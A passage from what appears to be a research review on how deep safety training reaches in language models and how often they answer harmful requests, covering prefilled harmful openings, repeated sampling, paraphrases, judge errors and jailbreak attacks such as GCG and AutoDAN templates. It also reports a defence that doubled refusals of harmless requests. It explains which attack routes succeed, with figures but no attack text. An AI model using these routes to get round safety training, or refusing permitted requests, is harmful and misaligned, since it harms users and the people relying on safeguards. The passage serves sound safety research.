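2. Late in an answer, p is above 1 − ε by assumption. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the model's predictions there is smaller than a constant times √(2ε).
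3. Ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation both add up log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, so the early tokens contribute most of the total gradient.
4. The first training step therefore hardly changes the model's late predictions. They stay almost certain, with a slightly larger ε, and the same argument applies to the next step. If the steps are small enough, the late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training.

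Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each token in these responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then settled at around 0.5.

The models do become more confident once an answer has taken a direction, whether they are refusing or giving a harmful answer. But 0.5 is far below the near-certainty the theorem requires. With ε at 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction in the gradient. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they have found only a "soft" version of the property, but argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well. That may be true, but the size of the gradient depends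 on the probability of the exact token, even if other tokens would mean the same thing. Their mechanism could explain why training favours early tokens, but it hardly explains why training would leave later ones almost unchanged.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a 2025 paper, instead attributes safety training's stronger effect on early tokens to the training objective. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many parts of the answer. The signal from late tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. This would apply to almost any way of training a language model. If it were the main cause, changing the training examples should make little difference.

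### Training a model to recover

Changing the training examples makes a large difference. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer is harmful for up to 100 tokens and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on these together with harmless instructions. As intended, the model then diverged more from the base model at later tokens. When answers were started with 40 harmful tokens, the fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a standard comparison of general answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

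The retrained model also did better against attacks that don't set the answer's opening. The success rate of suffixes found by computer search fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another, and the model was less likely to give harmful answers under repeated sampling. This suggests that much of these attacks' success came from the model continuing after a compliant start. Since the suffixes still worked nearly a fifth of the time, either the recovery training was incomplete or some attacks also make the model more likely to continue a harmful answer.

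Preference training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a staged version. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression per token across three models was 3.3 with the ordinary version and 9.0 with the staged one. Models trained with the staged version also resisted harmful openings better.

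However, a model that has learned to recover from one kind of harmful context may not recover from another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been given recovery training. When its answer was started with 500 tokens of harmful text, the model refused to continue only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, though the ordinary chat version refused at most 1.3% of the time.

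Length is not the only thing that matters. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to produce harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even though their answers had begun with a normal refusal. They then compared two kinds of recovery training on the Llama model, using harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens:

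| Training | Harmful rate, passage at the start | Harmful rate, passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from passages inside refusals | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Each kind of recovery training helped in both situations, but it helped most in the one it covered. "Depth" is therefore only a rough description of what these models lack. The original chat model tends to continue in the direction of the most recent text, and starting with a few words of refusal does not stop it from complying later.

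The tendency to refuse has not disappeared by that point, either. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this by inserting, midway through a harmful answer, the special tokens that mark the start of an assistant reply. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. An aligned model deep inside a harmful answer therefore still differs from a base model, even if the two make much the same predictions until the context changes.

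### Newer models and models that reason first

The older finding still holds for many newer models in that they tend to continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun. It is less reliable as a general account of what safety training does, because some recent methods change much more than the answer's opening.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a harmful opening of 25 tokens reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer openings, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures may slightly overstate the problem, because the test looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would miss a model that steered away from the harmful subject without using one.

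A model can have this weakness and still be among the safest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and ranked two versions of gpt-oss in the top three for safety. It also tested eight commercial models and warned that services remain at risk if they let users write the beginning of an answer.

The gpt-oss models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that this reasoning mostly does not remove the problem, even though it lets the model think about a request before committing to an answer. The paper tested gpt-oss-20B and three other open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, using difficult test sets because the usual ones had become too easy.

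A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning whether it would eventually refuse. Its score ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first word itself had almost no predictive value. This doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, because the outcome of an obvious request should be predictable however the model reaches it.

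Ri and colleagues also fixed the first 20% of a model's reasoning and sampled several final answers from there. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. On a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split, disagreement averaged less than 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. The reasoning often contained passages that seemed to reconsider the decision, but about 74% of these came when one outcome was already at least 95% likely. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

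This is a looser kind of shallowness than the one Qi and colleagues described, because a fifth of a long chain of reasoning can be far more than a few tokens. These experiments also show when the outcome becomes fixed, not where in the answer training changed the model's behaviour. A refusal could be fixed from the start even if all of its text differs greatly from what the base model would write.

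Comparing a reasoning model with its base model is also difficult because reasoning training changes much more than safety behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured the KL divergence between versions of a small Qwen2.5 model. On adversarial prompts, the divergence was 19 between the base model and the ordinary instruction-following version, and 345 to 474 between the instruction-following version and three reasoning models. The figures for harmless prompts were almost the same, so most of this change had little to do with safety.

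*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing each reasoning model with the same model just before safety training. The training method rewards a model for identifying harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. On safety data, the divergence between the two models stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on general data it stayed low. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of safe responses to one set of attack prompts from 53.2% to 98.4%.

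This is clear evidence that safety training can change more than the opening of an answer, but it does not show that the model would recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, whereas Sun and colleagues describe their texts only as samples from a safety dataset. If those samples were mostly safe responses, the result shows that training changed how the model reasons and refuses, but we still do not know what the model would do partway through a harmful answer.

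*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the early decision instead of trying to remove it. Its models first write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then a reply. In one version, training rewards the correct label. Under attacks spread over several turns, this raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. It also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On one test, the rate of these refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

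Ma and colleagues report that the divergence caused by training extends over the assessment, peaks near the label and then fades. Their measurement supports this only indirectly, because they scored every model on replies by the original model, which had not been instructed to write an assessment or a label. They took the label's position from other outputs. Their measurement therefore shows how far into a reply the models differ, but not how they differ while writing an actual assessment.

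Their direct tests are more informative. They compared two versions of each model on 104 attack conversations. Both versions were instructed to write a label, but only one had the extra training. When the label was forced to be "refuse", even the versions without the extra training gave only safe replies. Forcing "comply" made those versions much less safe, while the versions with the extra training remained far safer. The extra training had therefore changed the reply as well as the label.

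How much harmful text that protection could withstand depended on the model. Ma and colleagues forced a "refuse" label and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. Without the extra training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the models' safety. With it, the Llama model lost its safety gradually as the harmful text grew longer, but the Qwen3 model did only slightly better than the version without the training, and no better once the harmful text was long enough.

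## How often does a model answer a harmful request that is put plainly?

Safety-trained models sometimes answer harmful requests that are put plainly, but the rate varies enormously from one request to the next, and published estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of sixty. To measure the rate, researchers leave the request unaltered and let the model write the whole answer. They then either sample many answers or add up the probabilities of the most likely ones. Supplying the first words of an answer doesn't measure this rate, because it shows how a model would continue an opening that it might never write itself.

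### Repeated tries

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, showed that an attacker could get harmful answers by changing only the sampling settings and leaving the request as it was. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the experiment generated eight answers to each request at each of 49 settings of temperature and similar controls. A scoring model picked the worst of the 392 answers, and the attack counted as a success if a judge called that answer harmful. The attack success rate on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 was 89%, compared with 31% for a well-known attack that searches for suffixes to add to the request, though the suffix attack had only one answer per request.

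Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 answers per request at every setting. A single answer had about a 20% chance of success at all settings except the highest temperatures, so most of the gain came from the extra tries. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even when p is 0.01, that chance reaches 98% over 392 tries.

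Temperature still had an indirect effect. Raising it made harmful answers less likely for many requests, but gave a small chance of one to others that had almost none. For example, two requests with harm probabilities of 0.40 and 0 have an average of 0.20, and 49 tries will almost certainly get a harmful answer to the first but never to the second. If the probabilities change to 0.30 and 0.10, the average stays the same, but 49 tries will almost certainly get a harmful answer to both.

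Later studies confirm that repetition alone goes a long way. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* used 100 requests from HarmBench. With no attack at all, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of them harmfully at least once in 50 tries, and 65% in 1,000. Preliminary runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave slightly lower figures for this model and allow a comparison with three others:

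| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Qi and colleagues trained the last model to recover from harmful openings. Both defences made harmful answers to plain requests much rarer, but neither eliminated them.

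In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 plain requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 answers, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models they tested, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers.

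The requests that never produced a harmful answer might still produce one. If 10,000 answers to a request are all harmless, the true probability of a harmful answer could be as high as about 0.0003, at the 95% confidence level.

### A few requests account for most of the harm

The 12% for a single try in the table above is an average over 100 requests. If every request had a 12% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, ten tries would produce at least one harmful answer for 72% of the requests, and 50 tries would do so for nearly all of them. The measured share after ten tries was 31%, so Llama 3.1 8B must answer some of these requests readily and others hardly ever.

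*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this kind of variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α/(α + β). The paper applies it to attack prompts, but the mathematics is the same for plain requests. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.88, the distribution matches the measured average of 12% and predicts that 30% of requests will produce a harmful answer within 10 tries, 47% within 100 and 60% within 1,000. The measured figures are 31%, 44% and 61%.

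Under this fitted distribution, about 9% of the requests get a harmful answer more than half the time, while about 43% get one less than once in a thousand tries, which is too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Other distributions might fit the four numbers equally well, but they would also have to be widely spread out. So no single rate usefully describes how often this language model answers plain harmful requests.

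Because of this spread, the chance of getting a harmful answer also depends on whether someone tries many requests or repeats one. With an average of 0.12, fifty tries on fifty different requests chosen at random will produce at least one harmful answer 99.8% of the time. Fifty tries on one randomly chosen request will do so less than half the time, because the model may almost never answer that request.

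### Adding up probabilities instead of sampling

Kapoor and colleagues estimate harm probability without drawing any samples. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a tree of the ways in which a model is likely to begin its answer:

1. Give the model the prompt and read off the probability of every possible next token.
2. Keep the most probable tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two of them.
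3. Do the same after each token kept, until the texts are eight tokens long. There can be at most 2⁸ = 256 of these.
4. Have a judge, here the language model Qwen2.5-7B, label each text as harmful or safe.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of each text, and add up those of the harmful texts.

The method does not rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. It treats everything it drops as leading to an unknown outcome.

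For example, in a tree two tokens deep, the first token might be "I" with probability 0.90 or "Here" with probability 0.06, and the method drops the other 0.04. After "I", the two most likely tokens cover 0.99 of the probability, and the judge labels both resulting texts safe. After "Here", the two most likely tokens cover 0.90, and the judge labels both texts harmful. The harmful probability is then 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054, the safe probability is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the remaining 0.055 is unknown. If the judge is right, the true probability of a harmful opening is between 0.054 and 0.109, and the method reports the lower figure.

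The earlier estimates of 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B came from this method. On the same 100 plain requests from the public test set JailbreakBench, a smaller Qwen2.5 model also scored 0.004, but Mistral-7B scored 0.211. All four models would have looked equally safe in a test with one greedy answer per request, although Mistral-7B was about fifty times as likely as the Qwen models to begin a harmful answer.

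The differences between the small figures are less meaningful because the tree leaves out some of the probability. If two tokens covered 99% of the probability at every step, the tree would keep at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total. That could leave nearly 8% unknown, almost forty times the estimate for Llama. Two tokens cover less where the wording is more open, and at 80% per step the tree would keep only 17% of the total after eight steps.

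To check their estimates, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured harm rates was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The method can therefore help identify the riskier prompts. But all 540 were attack prompts, made by applying 18 templates to 30 requests, so we can't tell from this check whether 0.002 is about right for a plain request.

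### Why the estimates disagree

An estimate of 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to square with harmful answers to 46% of requests in 50 tries. For any given average harm probability, repeated sampling finds the most harmful requests when they all have the same probability, and any variation between them lowers the total. An average of 0.002 therefore allows at most

1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 ≈ 9.5%

of requests to produce a harmful answer within 50 tries. Reaching 46% takes an average of at least 0.012, and the average measured from single answers was 0.12. Over 1,000 tries the limit rises to 86%, so the 65% found there would not by itself have revealed a conflict.

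The short horizon must be part of the explanation. Many harmful answers begin with a disclaimer or a neutral phrase, and a judge given only eight tokens may well label these openings safe. Angell and colleagues print an answer from this Llama model that starts by offering general information, warns that the activity is illegal and then lists steps. Their judge gave it 0.75 out of 1, high enough to count as harmful. The limit of two tokens per step also lowers the estimate, because it drops less common openings that may lead to harmful answers.

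The choice of requests and judges probably explains a larger part of the differences. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to none of the requests that Kapoor and colleagues used, 1.6% of those that Angell and colleagues used, and 16% of the HarmBench requests. Greedy decoding uses neither a tree nor repeated tries, so these differences must come from the requests, the judges or details of the set-up such as the system prompt.

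The judge in the HarmBench study was also often wrong. Two people checked 400 answers that it had scored as harmful, from all the attacks and models in the study. They agreed with it on 59% of the greedy answers. Where it had scored only one of several sampled answers as harmful, they agreed on 54%. The paper corrects its results under attack for these errors, which lowers them only slightly with 50 tries, because the judge had usually marked several answers to the same request as harmful. This correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but it may make the same mistake every time a certain kind of answer appears.

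Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much depends on the judge. They put 50 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. They then counted the requests with at least one harmful answer in four ways:

| How they judged the answers | Requests answered harmfully |
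|---|---|
| The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier calls it harmful | 80% |
| A language model finds it specific and convincing | 50% |
| One of the authors reads it | about 42% |

Some answers that passed the first test were incoherent text containing words from the request. The classifier in the second row comes from the study by Huang and colleagues, so the 89% reported there may also be too high. The reading by hand was informal and had no written criteria. Even so, the lowest figure is far above the result with one answer per request, where none of the three automatic judges flagged any answer as harmful.

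Results over 10,000 tries are especially vulnerable to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. The judge that Angell and colleagues used can't be that inaccurate, because it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those were false alarms, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would account for less than a quarter of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But judges can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, because vague, half-compliant answers are easier to misjudge than outright refusals.

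### The same request in other words

Measuring rare answers by brute force is slow, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, draw answers from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The average weight across all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the original model gives a harmful answer. The method works best when the two models are otherwise similar. One way used to keep them similar is to let the unsafe version write only the first part of an answer and have the original model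 finish it. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

They then used this method to study small changes in wording. They asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more likely to succeed. The paraphrases were generally equivalent to the originals, yet the harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, these were the estimates:

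| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The first two figures in the middle column are too small to confirm with ten thousand ordinary samples. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also tends to select some that are too high by chance. But when Angell and colleagues sampled answers normally to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer tries.

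For at least some requests, an ordinary rewording is enough to make a harmful answer fairly common. This weakens one argument for the separate-mode reading, that harmful answers are probable only in contexts no ordinary user would create. It also makes plain requests harder to distinguish from attack prompts, because the same words can come from an attacker who rephrased a question until it worked or from a user who happened to choose them first.

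### Forecasting the riskiest requests

If a few requests carry most of the risk, developers need to predict how bad the worst ones will be in a much larger set than they can test. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast this. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each, had a model without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions. The requests imitate people trying to get the information, so some may be attacks rather than plain requests, but nobody adapted them in response to the answers.

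The forecast starts with the harm probability p of each test request. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the highest harm probability one would expect among 1,000 requests. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. They assume the Gumbel form, for which the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

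log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for p gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

with c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a harm probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the power law it shrinks by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.00003 for the worst of 10,000 requests, 0.0004 for the worst of 100,000 and 0.003 for the worst of a million. A developer who tested 1,000 requests would see no probability above one in a million, but the same distribution would contain requests thousands of times as risky.

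Jones and colleagues compared this Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one, which assumes that the scores of all the requests follow a bell curve. (The values of −log p then have a log-normal distribution.) They made forecasts from up to 1,000 test requests and checked them against much larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

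| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen harm probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one answer per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so these forecasts are rough. For the highest harm probability, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The log-normal method does worse because it infers the extremes from typical requests, which provide little information about the few that the model answers readily.

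### Three things to count as a harmful output

Most of these forecasts did not use the probability of a harmful answer as such, because measuring it by sampling was too expensive. Jones and colleagues used three different measures:

- **A fixed string:** the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, word for word. This is cheap to compute, but misses every other wording.
- **A keyword:** the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the request and the words before it. This is just as cheap and usually much higher, because the model has already been given the start of a harmful answer. It describes the risk only where an attacker can prefill the answer.
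- **A useful answer:** the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. This is closest to what an attacker cares about, but a refusal that happened to mention the keyword would count too.

The probabilities of a fixed string, of a keyword given the words before it, and of any useful answer can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose the words before the keyword in a harmful sentence have a total probability of 10⁻⁸, the keyword then has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.1. The full string has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the model could give the same information in 200,000 equally likely wordings, the probability of a useful answer would be 10⁻⁴. All three numbers would be correct for the same model and request, but the string's probability would make the model look safe, and the keyword's would make it look as if it revealed the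 information half the time.

The errors in the table therefore show that the extremes of the two measures that take little compute are fairly predictable, but this is not quite the same as predicting harmful answers. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test of the third measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 requests and drawing 100 or 500 answers to each. They kept only substances for which none of the first 100 requests had a harm probability of 0.5 or more. Forecasts of the highest harm probability were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some request would exceed 0.5. Many, but not all, of the tails followed the expected straight line.

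Importance sampling reduces the computation needed for the third measure, but it requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the highest harm probabilities among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were accurate. Both forecasts depend on future requests resembling the test requests, which they won't if an attacker learns from each refusal.

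### What "rare" means at the scale of a public service

Most of these measurements come from small open models, and larger commercial ones may do better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 maintained a high rate of harmless answers to single harmful requests. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when the system prompt of its chat service included safety instructions, so the model must sometimes have mishandled such requests without them. The probability of a harmful answer to a plain request therefore depends on the service as well as the model.

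Even a very low rate can produce many harmful answers when a service handles enough requests. A service that answers a billion requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is plainly harmful, would receive 100,000 harmful requests a day. With an average harm probability of 0.12, it would give 12,000 harmful answers a day. At 0.002 it would give 200, and at one in a million it would give one every ten days. A test of 1,000 such requests, with one answer each, would produce no harmful answers 13.5% of the time at 0.002 and almost always at one in a million.

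If each try has a 0.002 probability of producing a harmful answer, an individual attacker needs 500 tries on average to get one. A computer program can easily make that many requests unless the service limits or monitors repeated ones. The attacker must also be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and none of the judges in these studies checked whether the instructions would work.

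## What does an attack do to the range of answers a model gives?

Attacks mostly make a model refuse less often. They have much less effect on what it writes when it complies, and many attacks still leave a harmful answer less likely than a harmless one. High published success rates often come from sampling many answers to each request. But some attacks, mainly those built on hand-written templates, make most of some models' answers harmful.

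### Refusals, useless answers and harmful answers

Beyer and colleagues give the most detailed measurements in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Three attacks (GCG, REINFORCE-GCG and BEAST) use a computer search to find text to add to the request. AutoDAN varies hand-written templates, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The researchers sampled answers to the prompts from every step of each attack, at a temperature of 0.7. A judge scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (maximally harmful).

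The scores tended to form two or three clusters. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. The clusters remained throughout the attacks, even under GCG, the most effective of the searches.

The harm probability of a prompt is therefore the product of two quantities:

H(x) = P(the model does not refuse) × P(the answer is harmful, given that the model does not refuse)

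On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG made the model refuse less often but hardly changed how harmful its non-refusals were. If 40% of a model's non-refusals are harmful and an attack cuts refusals from 70% to 10%, the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.12 to 0.36. Even if the attack eliminated refusals, that probability would only reach 0.40, because most of the answers would still be useless to the attacker.

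The pattern was similar for the other models, except for the version of Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings. For that model, the share of harmful answers among non-refusals changed during the GCG attack.

REINFORCE-GCG showed nearly the same pattern as GCG, even though it uses a judge's scores to look for prompts that produce harmful answers. The result is less surprising for GCG, because its search only tries to make the model begin with a compliant phrase. Beyer and colleagues first suspected that REINFORCE-GCG showed this pattern because its search and the final evaluation used different judges. They reran the search with the same judge for both and got similar results, so they leave the reason open.

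The stable share is also an average over requests. As an attack proceeds, the model starts answering requests it used to refuse, and these may be more or less likely to produce harmful answers than the others. The average could therefore stay the same even if the share changes for individual requests.

### Much of the searching adds little

If attacks mainly worked by finding better prompts, later prompts should succeed more often than earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues tested this by drawing the same number of answers at each step and comparing the results with the first prompt's. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved. BEAST improved on Llama 3.1 8B, and AutoDAN on a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, but both improved little or not at all on the other models.

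PAIR draws an answer at each of its 20 steps, so part of its success comes from having 20 tries. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B, AutoDAN had little room to improve because its hand-written templates already worked well at the first step.

An attack can have a high success rate either because it uses a context in which harmful answers are common or because it samples enough answers to include a rare harmful one.

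### How likely is a harmful answer after the attack?

If the continuation reading is right, harmful answers should have a higher total probability than refusals on a working attack prompt. The table shows how often Beyer and colleagues got a harmful answer after 250 steps of GCG, with one answer per request and with 50. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | One answer | At least one of 50 | Highest possible average where an attack succeeded within 50 |
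|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 4% | 52% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 18% |

The one-answer figure estimates the average probability of a harmful answer across all 100 requests. Dividing it by the share of requests that eventually produced a harmful answer gives an upper limit on the average probability for those requests, because it assumes the other requests had no chance of producing one. For Gemma, the attack eventually succeeded on 87% of requests, but a single answer to one of those requests was harmful less than a quarter of the time on average.

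These are averages, so harmful answers could still be the usual result for some requests. But if more than 40% of requests to Gemma had at least a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer, its average would exceed 20%. Harmful answers were therefore the less likely outcome for at least 60% of requests to Gemma and, by the same reasoning, at least 92% of requests to Llama 2.

This argument is much weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where it guarantees only 26%. A Beta distribution with α = 0.30 and β = 0.51 matches both measured figures and gives a rough estimate that harmful answers were more likely than not for about 36% of requests. This estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, found that a single Beta distribution could not describe its results. Some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, while many others succeeded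 rarely or never in 100 draws.

The judge's false alarms, described earlier, probably make the one-answer figures too high, though nobody checked how many harmful answers it missed.

However, models sometimes gave harmful answers even when they always chose the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of sampled answers were harmful, and the difference was not statistically significant.

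Beyer and colleagues also tested a version of GCG designed only to make the model's first word less predictable. On Gemma, a single answer was harmful 6% of the time, but at least one of 50 sampled answers was harmful for 79% of requests. On Llama 2, the figures were 1% and 55%. This attack succeeds by spreading probability over more openings, a few of which lead to harmful answers.

Those harmful answers began more like the models' normal answers to harmless requests than the answers from standard GCG did, which often forces a stock opening phrase. This somewhat supports the continuation reading, because the answers begin in an ordinary style even though they are improbable, but the evidence covers only their first words.

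### When harmful answers become the usual ones

AutoDAN's templates had a much larger effect. A single answer was harmful 71% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Gemma. When each request was answered 50 times, at least one answer was harmful for 96% of requests, for both models. On the two specially defended models, a single answer was harmful only 1% of the time, so whether a template makes harmful answers typical can depend on the model.

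Kapoor and colleagues found something similar in October 2026 with a fixed set of 18 known templates. For each request, they estimated the harm probability under every template and kept the highest. The last two columns below use the full answers they sampled for 30 of the requests.

| Model | Estimated harm probability, best template | Most it can average with a random template | Requests answered harmfully at least once |
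|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.906 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.907 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.39 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.144 | 0.15 | 76.7% |

The values of 0.78 to 0.91 describe the best of 18 templates for each request, so they are compatible with the much lower figures for GCG. Most templates did far worse. Kapoor and colleagues report that for Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers were 7.43 times as common with the template that had the highest estimate as with one chosen at random. Since no template can produce harmful answers more than 100% of the time, a random one must have averaged at most 1/7.43, or about 13%.

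The two studies also used different kinds of attack and mostly different models. A template can surround the request with a fictional setting or assign the model a character, while GCG only adds a suffix. Llama 3.1 8B was the only ordinary chat model in both studies, and the best template gave an estimate of just 0.144 for it.

That estimate may be too low, because AutoDAN's templates produced harmful answers 71% of the time on the same model. As with plain requests, judging an answer by only its first eight tokens can miss harm that appears later.

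It can also produce estimates that are too high, because an answer may begin by complying and then become useless. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues used their estimates to guide an automated search for attack prompts. Against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 73.3% of the searches found at least one fully successful prompt. When they took the prompt with the highest estimated harm probability from each search, only 31.7% of those prompts succeeded. The figures of around 0.9 are therefore better evidence that the models usually began to comply than that they usually gave a complete harmful answer.

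### Random changes and repeated tries

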